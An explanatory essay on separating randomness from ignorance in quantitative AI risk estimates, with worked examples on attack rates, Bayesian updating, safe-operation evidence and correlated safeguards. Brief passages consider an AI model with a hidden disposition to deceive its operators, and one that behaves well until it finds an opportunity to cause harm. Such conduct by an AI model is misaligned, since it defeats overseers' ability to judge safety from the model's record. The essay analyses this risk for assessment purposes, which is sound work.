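# Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in quantitative AI risk estimates

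## What do randomness and ignorance mean in a risk estimate?

A quantitative AI risk estimate is a number or range of numbers for how likely artificial intelligence is to contribute to some harm and how severe that harm would be. The harm might be a large cyberattack, an engineered epidemic or the loss of human control over an AI system. Such estimates involve two kinds of uncertainty. *Aleatory uncertainty* is uncertainty represented as randomness in a given model. For example, a modeller may know exactly how often attacks happen on average but be unable to tell whether one will happen this year. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from lack of knowledge, such as not knowing the average frequency of attacks. Risk analysts in many fields draw this distinction, though it is open to dispute whether it is a fact about the world or a modeller's choice.

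The word "aleatory" comes from the Latin *alea*, the rolling of dice, according to TU Delft's *Uncertainty Classification*. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, describes a six-sided die of which an observer has seen only three faces, one with a star and two blank. The observer can't be sure whether the next roll will show a star, both because the roll is random (aleatory uncertainty) and because the observer doesn't know what is on the other three faces (epistemic uncertainty). Looking at a fourth face would reduce the observer's ignorance but not the randomness of the roll.

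The die must have one, two, three or four stars, so over many rolls the share of stars will settle near 1/6, 2/6, 3/6 or 4/6. Suppose the observer takes the visible faces as a guide and gives each hidden face, independently, a one-in-three chance of having a star. The probabilities of those four shares are then about 30%, 44%, 22% and 4%, and their average is 1/3. Someone who had seen all six faces and counted two stars would also answer 1/3, from a much better position. (Lohn's own preference is for Belief and Plausibility, two measures of evidence that require no guess about the hidden faces.)

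Real studies also involve both randomness and ignorance. *Representation of Analysis Results Involving Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Helton, Johnson and colleagues, 2008) gives the weather at the moment of a major chemical accident as an example of randomness, since it affects how many people outside the plant are harmed and nobody can predict it. Its example of ignorance is the average permeability of the ground in a groundwater study, a single fixed value that nobody can know with certainty. Other writers call randomness "irreducible" uncertainty and ignorance "reducible" uncertainty. *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (Kutej and Rass, 2026) notes that more data can still improve an analyst's description of the randomness, even though it doesn't reduce the randomness itself.

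Most of the uncertainty in AI risk estimates comes from ignorance rather than randomness. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) attribute this to the lack of historical data, outside researchers' limited access to the systems, and the way developers make them, by fitting billions of internal values to data instead of designing parts whose function they understand. Lohn distinguishes cyber intrusions, which are common enough for statistics, from an AI-caused catastrophe on the largest scale, which has no historical record. In one study that Lohn cites, a group of sceptics put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.001 and a group of concerned forecasters put it at 0.25, a 250-fold difference.

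### Risk as scenarios, likelihoods and consequences

*On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) defines risk as the answer to three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? Each answer is a triplet (sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ) of a scenario, its likelihood and its damage, and the risk is the set of all triplets. The paper rejects the common formula "probability times consequence" because it treats very different situations as equal. A one-in-a-million chance of losing $1 billion and a certain loss of $1,000 have the same product, but few people would be indifferent between them.

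To draw the set as a curve, an analyst sorts the scenarios by damage and adds up the likelihoods, starting from the worst. For each level of damage, the curve gives the probability of that much or more. Kaplan and Garrick found that someone always asks how confident the analyst is in the curve. The question is awkward because the curve already expresses the analyst's confidence, but they thought it raised a valid point. To address it, they separated two ideas that are usually both called "probability".

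They use *frequency* for the outcome of repeated trials, including trials that happen only in a thought experiment, and *probability* for a degree of confidence. They set the scale for probability with a lottery basket of 1,000 numbered coupons. A probability of 0.632 means the confidence a person has that a blind draw will produce coupon 632 or lower. Two people who share that scale can apply it to a horse race or any other event that happens once.

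A coin shows what the separation achieves. If someone asks for the chance of heads on the next toss, the answer is a single number. If someone asks what fraction of 10,000 tosses will be heads, the honest answer is a curve, because the coin may not be fair. Averaging over the curve gives back the single number:

P(heads) = ∫ φ p(φ) dφ

where φ is the fraction of heads and p(φ) is the probability density that the person gives to that fraction. No calculation leads the other way, from the number to the curve. Kaplan and Garrick call this format "probability of frequency". The frequency, or rate, describes randomness, and the distribution over the rate describes ignorance. A more general name for a probability distribution over the possible values of a probability or rate is a *second-order distribution*. The four percentages for the half-seen die are a small one.

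Looking back on this work in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, Kaplan (1997) judged probability of frequency to be the most general and most useful way of expressing likelihood, because it requires only that one can imagine repeating the situation. For turbine failures this is a small assumption, since power plants have years of records. It is a much bigger assumption for an AI catastrophe, because nobody can rerun the century and count how often one occurs. The "frequency" is then more a property of the model than of anything observable.

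### The terms that describe a distribution

The *median* of a distribution has half of the probability on each side. A *percentile* is the value below which a given percentage of the probability lies, so 5% lies below the 5th percentile and 95% below the 95th. The *mean* is the average of all possible values, each weighted by its probability. A small chance of a very large value can pull the mean far above the median.

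*Uncertainty and Uncertainties*, a training lecture from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, gives a distribution for a failure rate, with a median of 0.000046 and a 95th percentile of 0.000078. An analyst who holds that distribution thinks the true rate is equally likely to be above or below the median and is 95% confident that it is below 0.000078. Published AI risk models now contain distributions of the same type. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) plots one for each of nine attack scenarios to show how uncertain experts are about the mean annual risk.

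*Parameter uncertainty* is ignorance about the value of a number in a model whose structure the analyst takes as given. *Model uncertainty* is ignorance about which structure or equations describe the risk. In its guidance on nuclear risk assessment, the NRC says model uncertainty arises when several approaches are available and none is clearly more correct than the others. Touzet and colleagues give an AI example in which a simple model of phishing treats every attempt as independent. In reality, attackers learn from their first 100 failures and design the 101st attempt accordingly, so the model underestimates the chance of an eventual breach. Collecting more data improves the estimate of a parameter, but it won't correct a false assumption such as independence. Scenarios missing from the model are another source of error.

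### A hypothetical model of AI-assisted attacks

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, build their models from four factors: how many actors carry out a type of attack, how many attempts each makes per year, how likely they are to succeed at the steps involved, and how much damage a success does. The running example is a hypothetical model that simplifies this pattern. It leaves out damage and reduces the steps to one overall chance of success, and all of its numbers are invented. The yearly rate of major AI-assisted attacks is

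λ = N × a × p

where N is the number of capable groups, a is the number of attempts per group per year and p is the chance that an attempt succeeds.

| Input | Median | Error factor | 5th percentile | 95th percentile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable groups (N) | 20 | 3 | 6.7 | 60 | 25 |
| Attempts per group per year (a) | 0.5 | 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.55 |
| Chance of success per attempt (p) | 0.001 | 10 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.0027 |

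The *error factor* is the 95th percentile divided by the median. All three inputs are *lognormal*, meaning that their logarithms follow the normal, bell-shaped distribution. A lognormal quantity is never negative and has a long tail towards high values. Its uncertainty is multiplicative, so the number of groups is as likely to be more than three times the median as less than a third of it.

Britton, Al Hassan and Ring, in *Uncertainty Estimation Cheat Sheet for Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, consider the lognormal a good choice for uncertain failure rates and give the formulas behind the table. The spread of the logarithm is σ = ln(error factor) / 1.645, and the mean is the median times exp(σ²/2). Widening a lognormal around a fixed median therefore raises its mean. In their own example, with a median of 50 failures per million hours, the mean is about 62 at an error factor of 3 and 122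 at an error factor of 9. In the attack model the effect is strongest for the chance of success, where σ is 1.40 and the mean is 2.7 times the median. (A lognormal has no upper limit, so this input could in theory exceed 1, which makes no sense for a chance. The probability of that is below one in a million.)

Multiplying the three medians gives a rate of 0.01, or one attack per century on average. If the inputs are independent, 0.01 is also the median of λ, which is lognormal with a 5th percentile of about 0.0007, a 95th percentile of about 0.14 and a mean of about 0.036.

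So far the model describes only ignorance about the rate. The randomness comes in with the number of attacks in a given year, which, once the rate is fixed, follows the *Poisson* distribution:

P(k attacks) = λᵏ e^(−λ) / k!

This is the standard formula for counting events that occur independently and at a constant average rate, and nuclear analysts use it for events that start accidents. At λ = 0.01, the chance of a year without an attack is 99.0%, the chance of exactly one attack is 0.99%, and the chance of two or more is 0.005%. The chance of at least one attack in a year is 13% at the 95th percentile of the rate and 0.07% at the 5th.

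The table omits model uncertainty. One spectacularly successful attack might inspire imitators. Attacks would then come in clusters, and the Poisson formula would be wrong whatever the rate. The NRC similarly warns that analysts in its field typically adopt the Poisson model, although it doesn't suit every situation.

### What "a 1% annual risk" can mean

Two similar failure rates can rest on very different amounts of evidence. In records from the NRC lecture, explosive valves failed 3 times in 713 trials (0.42%), and emergency diesel generators failed 214 times in 75,452 trials (0.28%). A failure rate estimated from k failures has a relative standard error of roughly 1/√k, which is 58% for the valves and 7% for the generators. The generator estimate is therefore much more precise, which a reader could not tell from the two percentages alone.

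The average can also be a value that the true rate cannot have. Apostolakis (2007), in the lecture slides *RPRA 5. Data Analysis*, considers a component whose failure rate is either 0.01, with probability 0.4, or 0.001, with probability 0.6. The mean, 0.0046, is the right figure for a bet on the next period, but it is not the component's failure rate in either case.

Two hypothetical analysts each report a 1% annual risk of a major attack. One bases a rate of 0.01 per year on a long, stable record of attacks. The other thinks there is a 90% chance that the attack is impossible and a 10% chance that it is feasible and happens at a rate of 0.1 per year. Both get a probability of about 1% for the coming year, so they should accept the same odds on a bet about that year.

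The two analysts' estimates diverge when new evidence arrives. After a single attack, the first analyst's estimate barely changes, but the second can be certain that the rate is 0.1, ten times the earlier average. If ten years pass without an attack instead, the first analyst's estimate again changes little. The second revises the estimate using Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities in light of evidence. If the rate were 0.1, ten years without an attack would have a probability of e⁻¹, or 37%, so the probability that the attack is feasible falls from 10% to 3.9% and the average rate falls to 0.0039.

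Lohn makes the same complaint about forecasts of AI catastrophe, where a forecaster may give a probability of 0.25 with strong evidence on both sides or with almost no evidence on either.

The running example illustrates a third reading, since its 1% is a median. The mean rate is higher, at 3.6% a year. The difference matters in practice where the law requires a probability of harm. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) describes disagreement over how epistemic uncertainty should enter that probability. One option is to take a low quantile to spare developers unnecessary requirements, but this underestimates the risk. An analyst who used the 5th percentile for the hypothetical model would report a rate of 0.07% a year, about a fiftieth of the mean.

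## Is the line between randomness and ignorance a fact or a modelling choice?

Many definitions present randomness and ignorance as different in nature. The comparison table in Kutej and Rass lists aleatory uncertainty as objective and epistemic uncertainty as subjective. *Distinguishing and integrating aleatoric and epistemic variation in uncertainty quantification* (Chowdhary and Dupuis, 2018) calls aleatory variables "truly random". *Aleatory or epistemic?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009) instead defines an uncertainty as epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it with more data or a better model, and as aleatory otherwise. Two modellers can therefore classify the same quantity differently, as can one modeller in different years.

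The National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty*, a review of methods for estimating earthquake hazard, compares two models of earthquakes in a region. In the simpler model, earthquakes strike at random across the region at a constant average rate. The finer model has an uncertain number of faults, each with an uncertain position, orientation and stress. The mean hazard is about the same in both because so little is known about the faults. But much more of the uncertainty counts as ignorance in the finer model, so the percentiles differ, including the median. The review concludes that the division between randomness and ignorance is ambiguous unless one accepts that all uncertainty is ignorance.

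The hypothetical attack model behaves in the same way. The wide spread in its chance of success per attempt could mean that every attempt has the same unknown chance. It could also mean that the chance varies between attempts, because some targets have weak defences, and that the analyst knows how it varies. In that case, only the mean chance, 0.0027, affects the yearly rate, and the only things the analyst doesn't know are the number of groups and the number of attempts.

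| What the spread in the chance of success means | Median rate | 5th percentile | 95th percentile | Mean rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance about one common chance | 0.010 | 0.0007 | 0.14 | 0.036 |
| Known variation between attempts | 0.027 | 0.0073 | 0.098 | 0.036 |

Both rows have the same mean, but the 95th percentile is about 200 times the 5th in the first row and 13 times in the second. The University of Waterloo's *Separation of aleatory and epistemic uncertainties in probabilistic assessments* says the main difficulty in keeping the two kinds apart is that inputs are labelled arbitrarily. Winkler (1996), in *Uncertainty in probabilistic risk assessment*, would rather avoid the labels. He holds that at a basic level "uncertainty is uncertainty", and that the labels stand in for practical questions analysts could tackle directly, such as how to structure a model and what information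 to gather.

### Are there unknown probabilities?

Subjective Bayesians go further and deny that there are unknown probabilities. Frank Ramsey in Cambridge and Bruno de Finetti in Italy arrived at this position independently in the 1920s. As Gillies explains in *The subjective theory*, they took a probability to be a particular person's degree of belief, measured by the odds at which that person would bet, so one should speak of Ms A's probability or Mr B's, never of *the* probability. On this view, an analyst who is unsure whether an attack will happen is uncertain only about the attack, because there is no true probability to estimate.

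De Finetti summed this up in the phrase "probability does not exist". Costa (2026), in *What De Finetti Really Meant When He Said "Probability Does Not Exist"*, says he was denying only that probability is an objective property of the world. The statistician David Spiegelhalter defends a similar view in Scientific American's *Probability Probably Doesn't Exist*. Anyone can check a temperature forecast against a thermometer, but no instrument measures the true probability of rain. Spiegelhalter sometimes asks an audience for the chance that a coin will land heads. Their answer of "50–50" depends on trusting him, and he then reveals that the coin has two heads.

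This seems to leave second-order distributions with nothing to be about. A distribution over the rate of attacks looks like beliefs about an unknown probability, and de Finetti said that unknown probabilities do not exist. He resolved the difficulty with a theorem about sequences of events.

A person's beliefs about a sequence are *exchangeable* if the order of the outcomes doesn't change the probability they give the sequence. *Chance is in the Map, not the Territory* gives the example of marbles drawn from an urn, where "red, blue, red" seems exactly as likely as "blue, red, red". Exchangeability is a weaker assumption than independence. Somebody with exchangeable beliefs can learn from a hundred red marbles in a row that red is common, but if they treated the draws as independent, those marbles wouldn't change their prediction for the next one.

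De Finetti proved that anyone with exchangeable beliefs about a sequence that could go on indefinitely must assign probabilities of the form

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∫ φʰ (1 − φ)ᵗ p(φ) dφ

where h is the number of heads and t the number of tails among the n outcomes. This is the formula for a coin with an unknown fraction of heads φ and a second-order distribution p(φ) over it. For a single toss that lands heads, it reduces to Kaplan and Garrick's equation for the next toss.

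*De Finetti's Gambit* (Schwarz 2025) sketches a proof in which the n outcomes are the start of a much longer sequence. If the share of heads in the whole sequence, φ, is known, the first n outcomes are like balls drawn without replacement from an urn with that share of white balls, because every order is equally likely. As the urn grows, not replacing the balls matters less and less, and the draws become independent, each with chance φ of being white. The person does not know φ, so they average over its possible values with weights p(φ). The proof does not require the coin itself to have a real chance of landing heads.

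The theorem also turns a second-order distribution into statements about events, which a sceptic about chances can accept. The two hypothetical analysts each reported a 1% annual risk, one from a long record of attacks and the other from a 10% belief that attacks are feasible at a rate of 0.1 a year. They can express their disagreement without mentioning a rate. They agree about next year, but if an attack happened then, the first would still put the probability for the year after at about 1%, and the second would put it at 9.5%. The variance of p(φ) equals the probability of two events in a row minus the square of the probability of one, so for a given probability of one event, a wider second-order distribution implies a larger revision after an event occurs.

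The theorem doesn't establish whether beliefs should be exchangeable. The assumption fits well for test prompts put to an unchanged AI model in random order, but not for calendar years, because AI capabilities are growing and an attack is more plausible in the tenth year than in the first. The theorem therefore doesn't justify using a single fixed rate across a decade of AI progress.

### The case for real frequencies

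The half-life of a radioactive substance, the time it takes for half of its atoms to decay, looks like a fact about the substance, but a strict follower of de Finetti can't call it one. Schwarz imagines two scientists with very different beliefs about outcomes, whose textbooks give widely different half-lives for the same kind of radium. At least one of them seems to be wrong. To fix this, Schwarz keeps de Finetti's mathematics but declares some starting beliefs irrational.

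Realists about chance think probabilities are features of the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* describes several versions of this view. Frequentists identify a probability with the share of cases in which something happens. Propensity theorists think that a physical set-up has a tendency to produce certain outcomes. David Lewis took chances to be the probabilities in the summary of the world's history that best balances simplicity, informativeness and fit. A well-known weakness of frequentism is the *reference class problem*. One person belongs to many groups with different survival rates, so there is no single frequency of survival to age 80. Similarly, an analyst could count AI-assisted attacks among all cyberattacks, or only among those by well-funded groups, and get a different rate each time.

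*Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* (Li, Valdebenito and colleagues, 2026) takes the realist side in engineering: "we are looking with imperfect glasses at a random reality". In its example, the wind on a building is random and the engineers' statistical description of it is imperfect. Even Spiegelhalter, who leaves quantum events out of the argument, grants that dice, roulette wheels, gas molecules and genetic inheritance behave as if they had objective probabilities. He does not extend this to risk analysis or catastrophe models.

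AI systems do produce one frequency like that of dice rolls. A language model usually writes by computing a probability for each possible next fragment of text and drawing one at random. For a fixed model, prompt and settings, the share of harmful answers over many runs settles down as reliably as the share of sixes over many rolls, and a tester can measure it. Testers have no comparable frequency to measure for the loss of human control over AI.

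Realists and subjectivists make the same calculations. Under Lewis's *Principal Principle*, someone who knows that the chance of an event is x, and has no inside information about the outcome, must believe in the event to degree x. A realist who doesn't know the chance averages over its possible values, using de Finetti's integral. The two sides disagree about whether p(φ) describes beliefs about a real quantity or only summarises beliefs about events.

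Structural engineers, who have to put failure probabilities in building codes, interpret them as degrees of belief. *Annex D* of the Joint Committee on Structural Safety's model code argues that interpreting them as frequencies would need a stable world and a very large amount of evidence. It requires only that carefully assessed probabilities be correct on average over many decisions. That standard is sensible for buildings, but it can't be checked for estimates of AI catastrophe risk because there will never be a large set of catastrophes to compare them with.

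### Sorting the uncertainties in AI risk

Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's definition allows AI quantities to be classified as aleatory or epistemic without settling the philosophical question, as long as the model is stated. The classifications below are for a model that covers one year and one existing AI system.

Uncertainty about whether a model will fail on the next prompt is aleatory, because the analyst knows roughly what kinds of prompts users send but not which one comes next. Uncertainty about the long-run failure rate is epistemic, and more testing reduces it.

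Uncertainty about whether an AI system will fail on a given prompt can change from aleatory to epistemic when the analyst's statistical model is refined. Suppose that a system gives harmful answers to 100 of 10,000 prompts, and the analyst treats each prompt as having a 1% chance of failure. The analyst then finds that 90 of the failures came from 200 prompts in one rare language. The failure rate is 45% in that language and about 0.1% elsewhere, so much of what looked like chance was ignorance about the effect of language. An attacker who learns of this effect can raise their chance of success from 1% to 45% by using that language.

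*Whether a trained model has a harmful disposition*, such as a tendency to deceive its operators, is epistemic. Training has finished, the model's internal values are fixed, and running the model again does not roll the dice again on what it is like. An analyst who gives the disposition a 10% probability does not expect it in one copy out of ten. Either all identical copies have it or none do. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen stress that ignorance can make otherwise random events dependent in this way, which affects how risk adds up across copies. (For a model of many future training runs, the share of runs that produce such a disposition would be a frequency, and the result of the next run could count as aleatory.)

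Attackers' decisions are harder to classify. The attackers know their own plans and a spy could discover them, so the uncertainty can be seen as ignorance. But an analyst without access to those plans can't reduce it, and may reasonably treat the timing of attacks as random while treating the number and skill of the groups as unknown. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) makes a similar division for false alarms from a detection system, where research can establish how often they occur but the timing of the next one stays random. Unlike sensors, attackers may respond to a blocked route by choosing another, so an attack rate estimated before the route was blocked may not hold afterwards.

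Uncertainty about when AI will acquire a given capability is mainly epistemic. The event happens once, and its timing depends on facts that research can partly uncover, such as how much computing power the task requires. Luck also affects the timing, for instance through who has an idea and when, but there are no repeated trials from which to estimate how much.

*The damage from one attack* involves both kinds of uncertainty. In the model, which organisation the attackers hit and whether its backups are working that day are random. The shape of the damage distribution is unknown, especially for losses larger than any on record. Straub, Betz and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support*, treat floods the same way. The highest future water level at a levee is random, while the parameters of its distribution and the strength of the levee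 are unknown.

### The same words in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" to describe the errors of a predictor, a program that learns from examples to give an answer for each input. Roughly, aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or missing information in the data, and epistemic uncertainty is the part that more training data could remove. A low value of either is weak evidence about the wider risk. A filter that detects dangerous requests may have low uncertainty on every prompt it sees, even though nobody knows how many attackers are trying to get past it.

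*Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) shows that the definitions also conflict. In its simplest example, a predictor has narrowed the candidate probabilities for an event to two, 0 and 1. One school measures epistemic uncertainty by how much the remaining candidates disagree, so here it is at its maximum. Another measures it by how many candidates remain, so it is close to zero. A third measures it by how much similar training data there was, so it gives no answer without further information.

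A common formula from the first school splits the total into a sum:

total uncertainty = average uncertainty within each candidate + disagreement between candidates

The first term on the right is supposed to be aleatoric and the second epistemic. If the two candidates in the example are equally credible, the total is one bit, the unpredictability of a fair coin, and all of it comes from disagreement between them. Real estimates separate the two terms much less cleanly. Kirchhof and colleagues cite tests that Mucsányi and others ran on twelve methods, in which the two estimates largely measured the same thing. Their rank correlation was between 0.8 and 0.999, where 1 would mean that both put every input in the same order.

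Definitions of aleatoric uncertainty conflict in a similar way. If a researcher fits a straight line to a curved relationship, some error remains however much data there is. Under some definitions that error is aleatoric, because more data can't remove it, while under others it is epistemic, because a curved model could. Kirchhof and colleagues would keep both terms for rough communication, but want researchers to state exactly what they mean and what task the estimate is for.

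### How irreducible is aleatory uncertainty?

The usual claim that aleatory uncertainty is irreducible holds only for a fixed model and a fixed stock of information. Once a coin has landed under someone's hand, only ignorance remains, but the right odds are still even. A language model's random draws typically come from a deterministic algorithm, so anyone who knew its starting value and the rest of the setup could in principle predict them. Kirchhof and colleagues adapt an engineering example from Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen to a chatbot that is asked an ambiguous question. The chatbot's uncertainty about the right answer looks irreducible given the conversation so far, but asking the user a follow-up question can reduce it. Uncertainty about radioactive decay may be strictly irreducible, but very little of the uncertainty in an AI risk model is of that kind.

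The useful question for an analyst is whether separating the two kinds of uncertainty changes anything. It makes no difference to a bet on a single event, as the covered coin shows, but it does affect predictions about several events. The second analyst above considers attacks in both of the next two years about nine times as likely as the first analyst does. The separation also affects how much an analyst should learn from new data, as the same two analysts show.

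For decisions, the National Academies panel advises using the mean alone if the estimate is unlikely to change over the life of a project. If new knowledge may change it, the possible changes matter too, because strengthening a finished building when the hazard proves higher than expected costs far more than the owner would save if it proved lower. Straub and colleagues note that analysts can average out the randomness before comparing options if the decision-maker's preferences are linear in the loss, meaning that one loss of $1 billion is as bad as a thousand losses of $1 million. With other preferences, averaging first can lead to the wrong choice.

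Researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory asked whether it matters which uncertainties an analyst calls epistemic in a model of safety margins in nuclear plants. They mention a view that doubt about the labels is unimportant as long as it doesn't affect what a decision-maker can learn from a study. In the hypothetical attack model, the choice of label could change the decision. If a regulator required the 95th percentile of the yearly rate to be below 0.1, the model would fail at 0.14 if the analyst treats the spread in the chance of success as ignorance, but pass at 0.098 if the analyst treats it as variation between attempts. Before applying such a rule, the regulator would need evidence about which reading is right, such as records of how often attempts succeed against well-defended and poorly defended targets.

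## When does a small risk add up over time and across copies?

Suppose that running one copy of an AI system for a month has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. If the analyst knows that this is the monthly rate and that the months are independent, the chance of getting through five years safely is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%, which leaves about a 95% chance of catastrophe. But an analyst who says "5%" may not mean that the months are independent with a known 5% rate.

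An assessor may think there is a 95% chance that the system is completely safe and a 5% chance that it is so dangerous that it causes a catastrophe as soon as anyone runs it. All the risk then falls in the first month, and the other 59 months add none, so the total over five years is still 5%.

An intermediate possibility is that the system has a constant monthly risk, q, whose value the analyst doesn't know. The *Beta distributions* are a standard family for quantities between 0 and 1, and one of them, Beta(1,19), has the density 19(1 − q)¹⁸. Its mean is 1/20, or 5%, its median is 3.6% and its 95th percentile is 14.6%. For any given q, the chance of 60 safe months is (1 − q)⁶⁰. Averaging over the possible values of q, from 0 to 1, gives

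P(60 safe months) = ∫ (1 − q)⁶⁰ × 19(1 − q)¹⁸ dq = 19 ∫ (1 − q)⁷⁸ dq = 19/79

The chance of safety is therefore 24% and the chance of catastrophe 76%. By Bayes' theorem, observing 60 safe months multiplies the original density by (1 − q)⁶⁰. The result is proportional to (1 − q)⁷⁸, so the updated distribution is Beta(1,79), with mean 1/80.

| What "5% a month" means | Chance of catastrophe in 60 months | Risk in the next month after 60 safe ones |
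|---|---|---|
| Known rate, independent months | 95% | 5% |
| Unknown constant rate, Beta(1,19) | 76% | 1.25% |
| 5% chance that the system is dangerous at once | 5% | 0% |

Multiplying the monthly chances of survival works in every row as long as the analyst updates them. When the rate is unknown, it is a mistake to keep using 5%, because each safe month is evidence that the rate is lower. The risk is 1/20 in the first month, 1/21 in the second if the first was safe, and so on down to 1/79 in the sixtieth. The chance of surviving all sixty months is 19/20 × 20/21 × … × 78/79, which again equals 19/79.

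*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) discusses a suggestion by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to cap the existential risk from each company at, for example, 1% a month, as judged by outside assessors. In Gan's scenario, development may take up to 30 months. If the assessors took all earlier safe months into account and still found a 1% risk every month, the total risk over 30 months would be 26%. If they made one estimate at the start and never revised it, the total could be much lower.

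The hypothetical attack model has the same feature. If the attack rate were known to equal its mean of 0.036 a year, the chance of at least one attack in ten years would be 30%. Averaging over the distribution of the rate gives 19%. Ten years without an attack would lower the mean rate to about 0.016 a year, assuming that AI progress had not changed the rate.

### Independence matters more than the type of uncertainty

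Whether a risk comes from randomness or ignorance doesn't reliably determine whether it adds up over time. Suppose that training is partly a matter of luck and 5% of training runs produce a system that will cause a catastrophe. The randomness operates only once, during training, so the risk from a single trained system stays at 5% however long it runs.

Risk that comes from ignorance can also add up. Suppose that 1% of all possible questions would lead a system to give a harmful answer, that nobody knows which ones, and that a safe answer to one question is no evidence about the next. The system's answer to each question is fixed, yet there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 different questions will get a harmful answer. How the risk adds up depends on whether getting through one month, or one question, changes the probability of getting through the next.

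Risk may also depend on events more than on time. Operators of large computer systems find that much of the danger comes from switching on new hardware or installing new software. An AI system might also be most dangerous when it is first deployed, in which case a constant monthly rate would overstate the later risk. Gan's model includes both patterns, using the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between state and step hazard. *State hazard* builds up with every month that a model of a given capability is in use, while *step hazard* comes from advancing to a stronger model. Slower development adds months of state hazard but doesn't change the step hazard of reaching a given capability. A pause prevents further step hazard while it lasts, but state hazard keeps building up from the models already in use.

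A falling average risk doesn't show that a system becomes safer as it runs. In the Beta example, every possible value of q is constant, and the average falls only because safe months make the high values less likely. The same ambiguity affects measurements of AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own. The evaluator METR measures how an agent's success rate declines on tasks that take humans longer. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) suggested that agents have a constant chance of failing per minute of human work. An agent would then succeed 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as those it completes half the time. Later analyses, including one by Ord, concluded that the chance of failure falls as a task goes on.

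Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the success curve cannot show that an agent's failure rate falls during a task. Tasks with constant but different failure rates can produce the same curve, because the longer tasks that an agent completes tend to be easy for their length. Running each task more than once helps distinguish the two explanations, since hidden differences between tasks make the same tasks succeed repeatedly. Zhao found no clear evidence of a falling failure rate for any model in METR's data. For five leading models in the older of two data releases, the evidence suggested a rising rate, but only under assumptions that can't be verified from the data.

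### What safe operation proves

Engineers who certify software for aircraft and nuclear plants have studied this problem for decades. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, write the chance of n uses without a failure as

P(n safe uses) = f + (1 − f)(1 − q)ⁿ

where f is the probability that the software has no dangerous fault and q is its chance of failing per use if it does have one. The second term shrinks towards zero as use continues, but f remains as a floor. Setting f to 0.95 and q to 1 gives the system that is either safe or dangerous at once. The formula helps to explain how anyone can certify an aircraft type that may make 100 million flights after perhaps a thousand test flights. Most of the confidence has to come from f, which rests on how carefully the developers designed and checked the software.

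*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) calculates how much a safe record adds to confidence in self-driving vehicles. The calculation starts with f, the prior probability that the vehicles have no fault that could cause an accident, and finds the most pessimistic prediction compatible with it. In the worst case, any fault causes failures rarely enough to have escaped notice so far but often enough to appear later. If f is 0.92, a fleet's accident-free record justifies 95% confidence that it will have no accidents over five times as much further driving.

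That allowance is in vehicle-months, so a growing fleet uses it up faster. With a one-year record, the allowance would last five years for a fleet of constant size, but about a year and a half for one that grows by the same number of vehicles every month. The spread of a popular AI model may be closer to exponential growth. If use doubles every six months, total past use eventually does too, and the allowance never lasts longer than about 15 months, however long the safe record.

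In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (2024), the same three researchers calculate how a small doubt about a safety claim affects the risk of a new system. Suppose a developer claims a failure probability of at most one in a billion per use. Assessors are 99% sure this is right, but think the probability could be as high as one in a thousand if the claim is wrong. The upper bound on the risk of the next use is then about one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the claimed figure. Nearly all of that risk comes from the 1% doubt, so reducing the claimed figure further would make almost no difference. Safe use lowers the bound, but slowly. With 80% confidence in a claim of one in 100,000, it takes 1,000 accident-free uses to bring the bound down to one in 10,000.

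These results hold only if future use resembles past use. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives a numerical example in which a self-driving vehicle moves to a new setting. After 200 failure-free scenarios there, assessors have 84.4% confidence in the vehicle's safety. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old setting raises this only to about 90%. Salako and Zhao (2022) write in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* that an assessment meant to be cautious can fail to be if assessors wrongly treat software runs as independent.

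AI systems raise a further difficulty if they might behave well until they have an opportunity to do harm. Suppose that the probability of a harmful disposition is 5%, and let s be the probability that a system with that disposition would have behaved well so far. After a period without harm, the probability of the disposition is

0.05s / (0.05s + 0.95)

If a harmful system has a 50% chance of acting each month, s is 1/64 after six months, and the probability that the system is harmful falls from 5% to 0.08%. If it would wait for an opportunity that has not yet come, s is 1 and the probability stays at 5% however many safe months pass. Safe operation is therefore strong evidence only if a harmful system would probably have acted by now. Operators may also give the system more access because of its good record, and so create the opportunity.

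### Safeguards that share an unknown weakness

Suppose that harm occurs only if two safeguards both fail, and that each fails with the same unknown probability q, distributed as Beta(1,19). Squaring the mean of 5% gives a joint failure probability of 0.0025. But, as with two events in a row, the joint probability is the mean of q², which exceeds the square of the mean by the variance:

E(q²) = 0.0025 + 0.0023 = 0.0048

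The true figure is almost twice as high. When q is high, both safeguards are weak, and most joint failures come from these cases. With three such safeguards, the probability that all three fail is 0.00065, about five times the cube of the mean. If the 5% is instead the chance that this type of safeguard doesn't work at all, the probability of joint failure is 5% with any number of safeguards.

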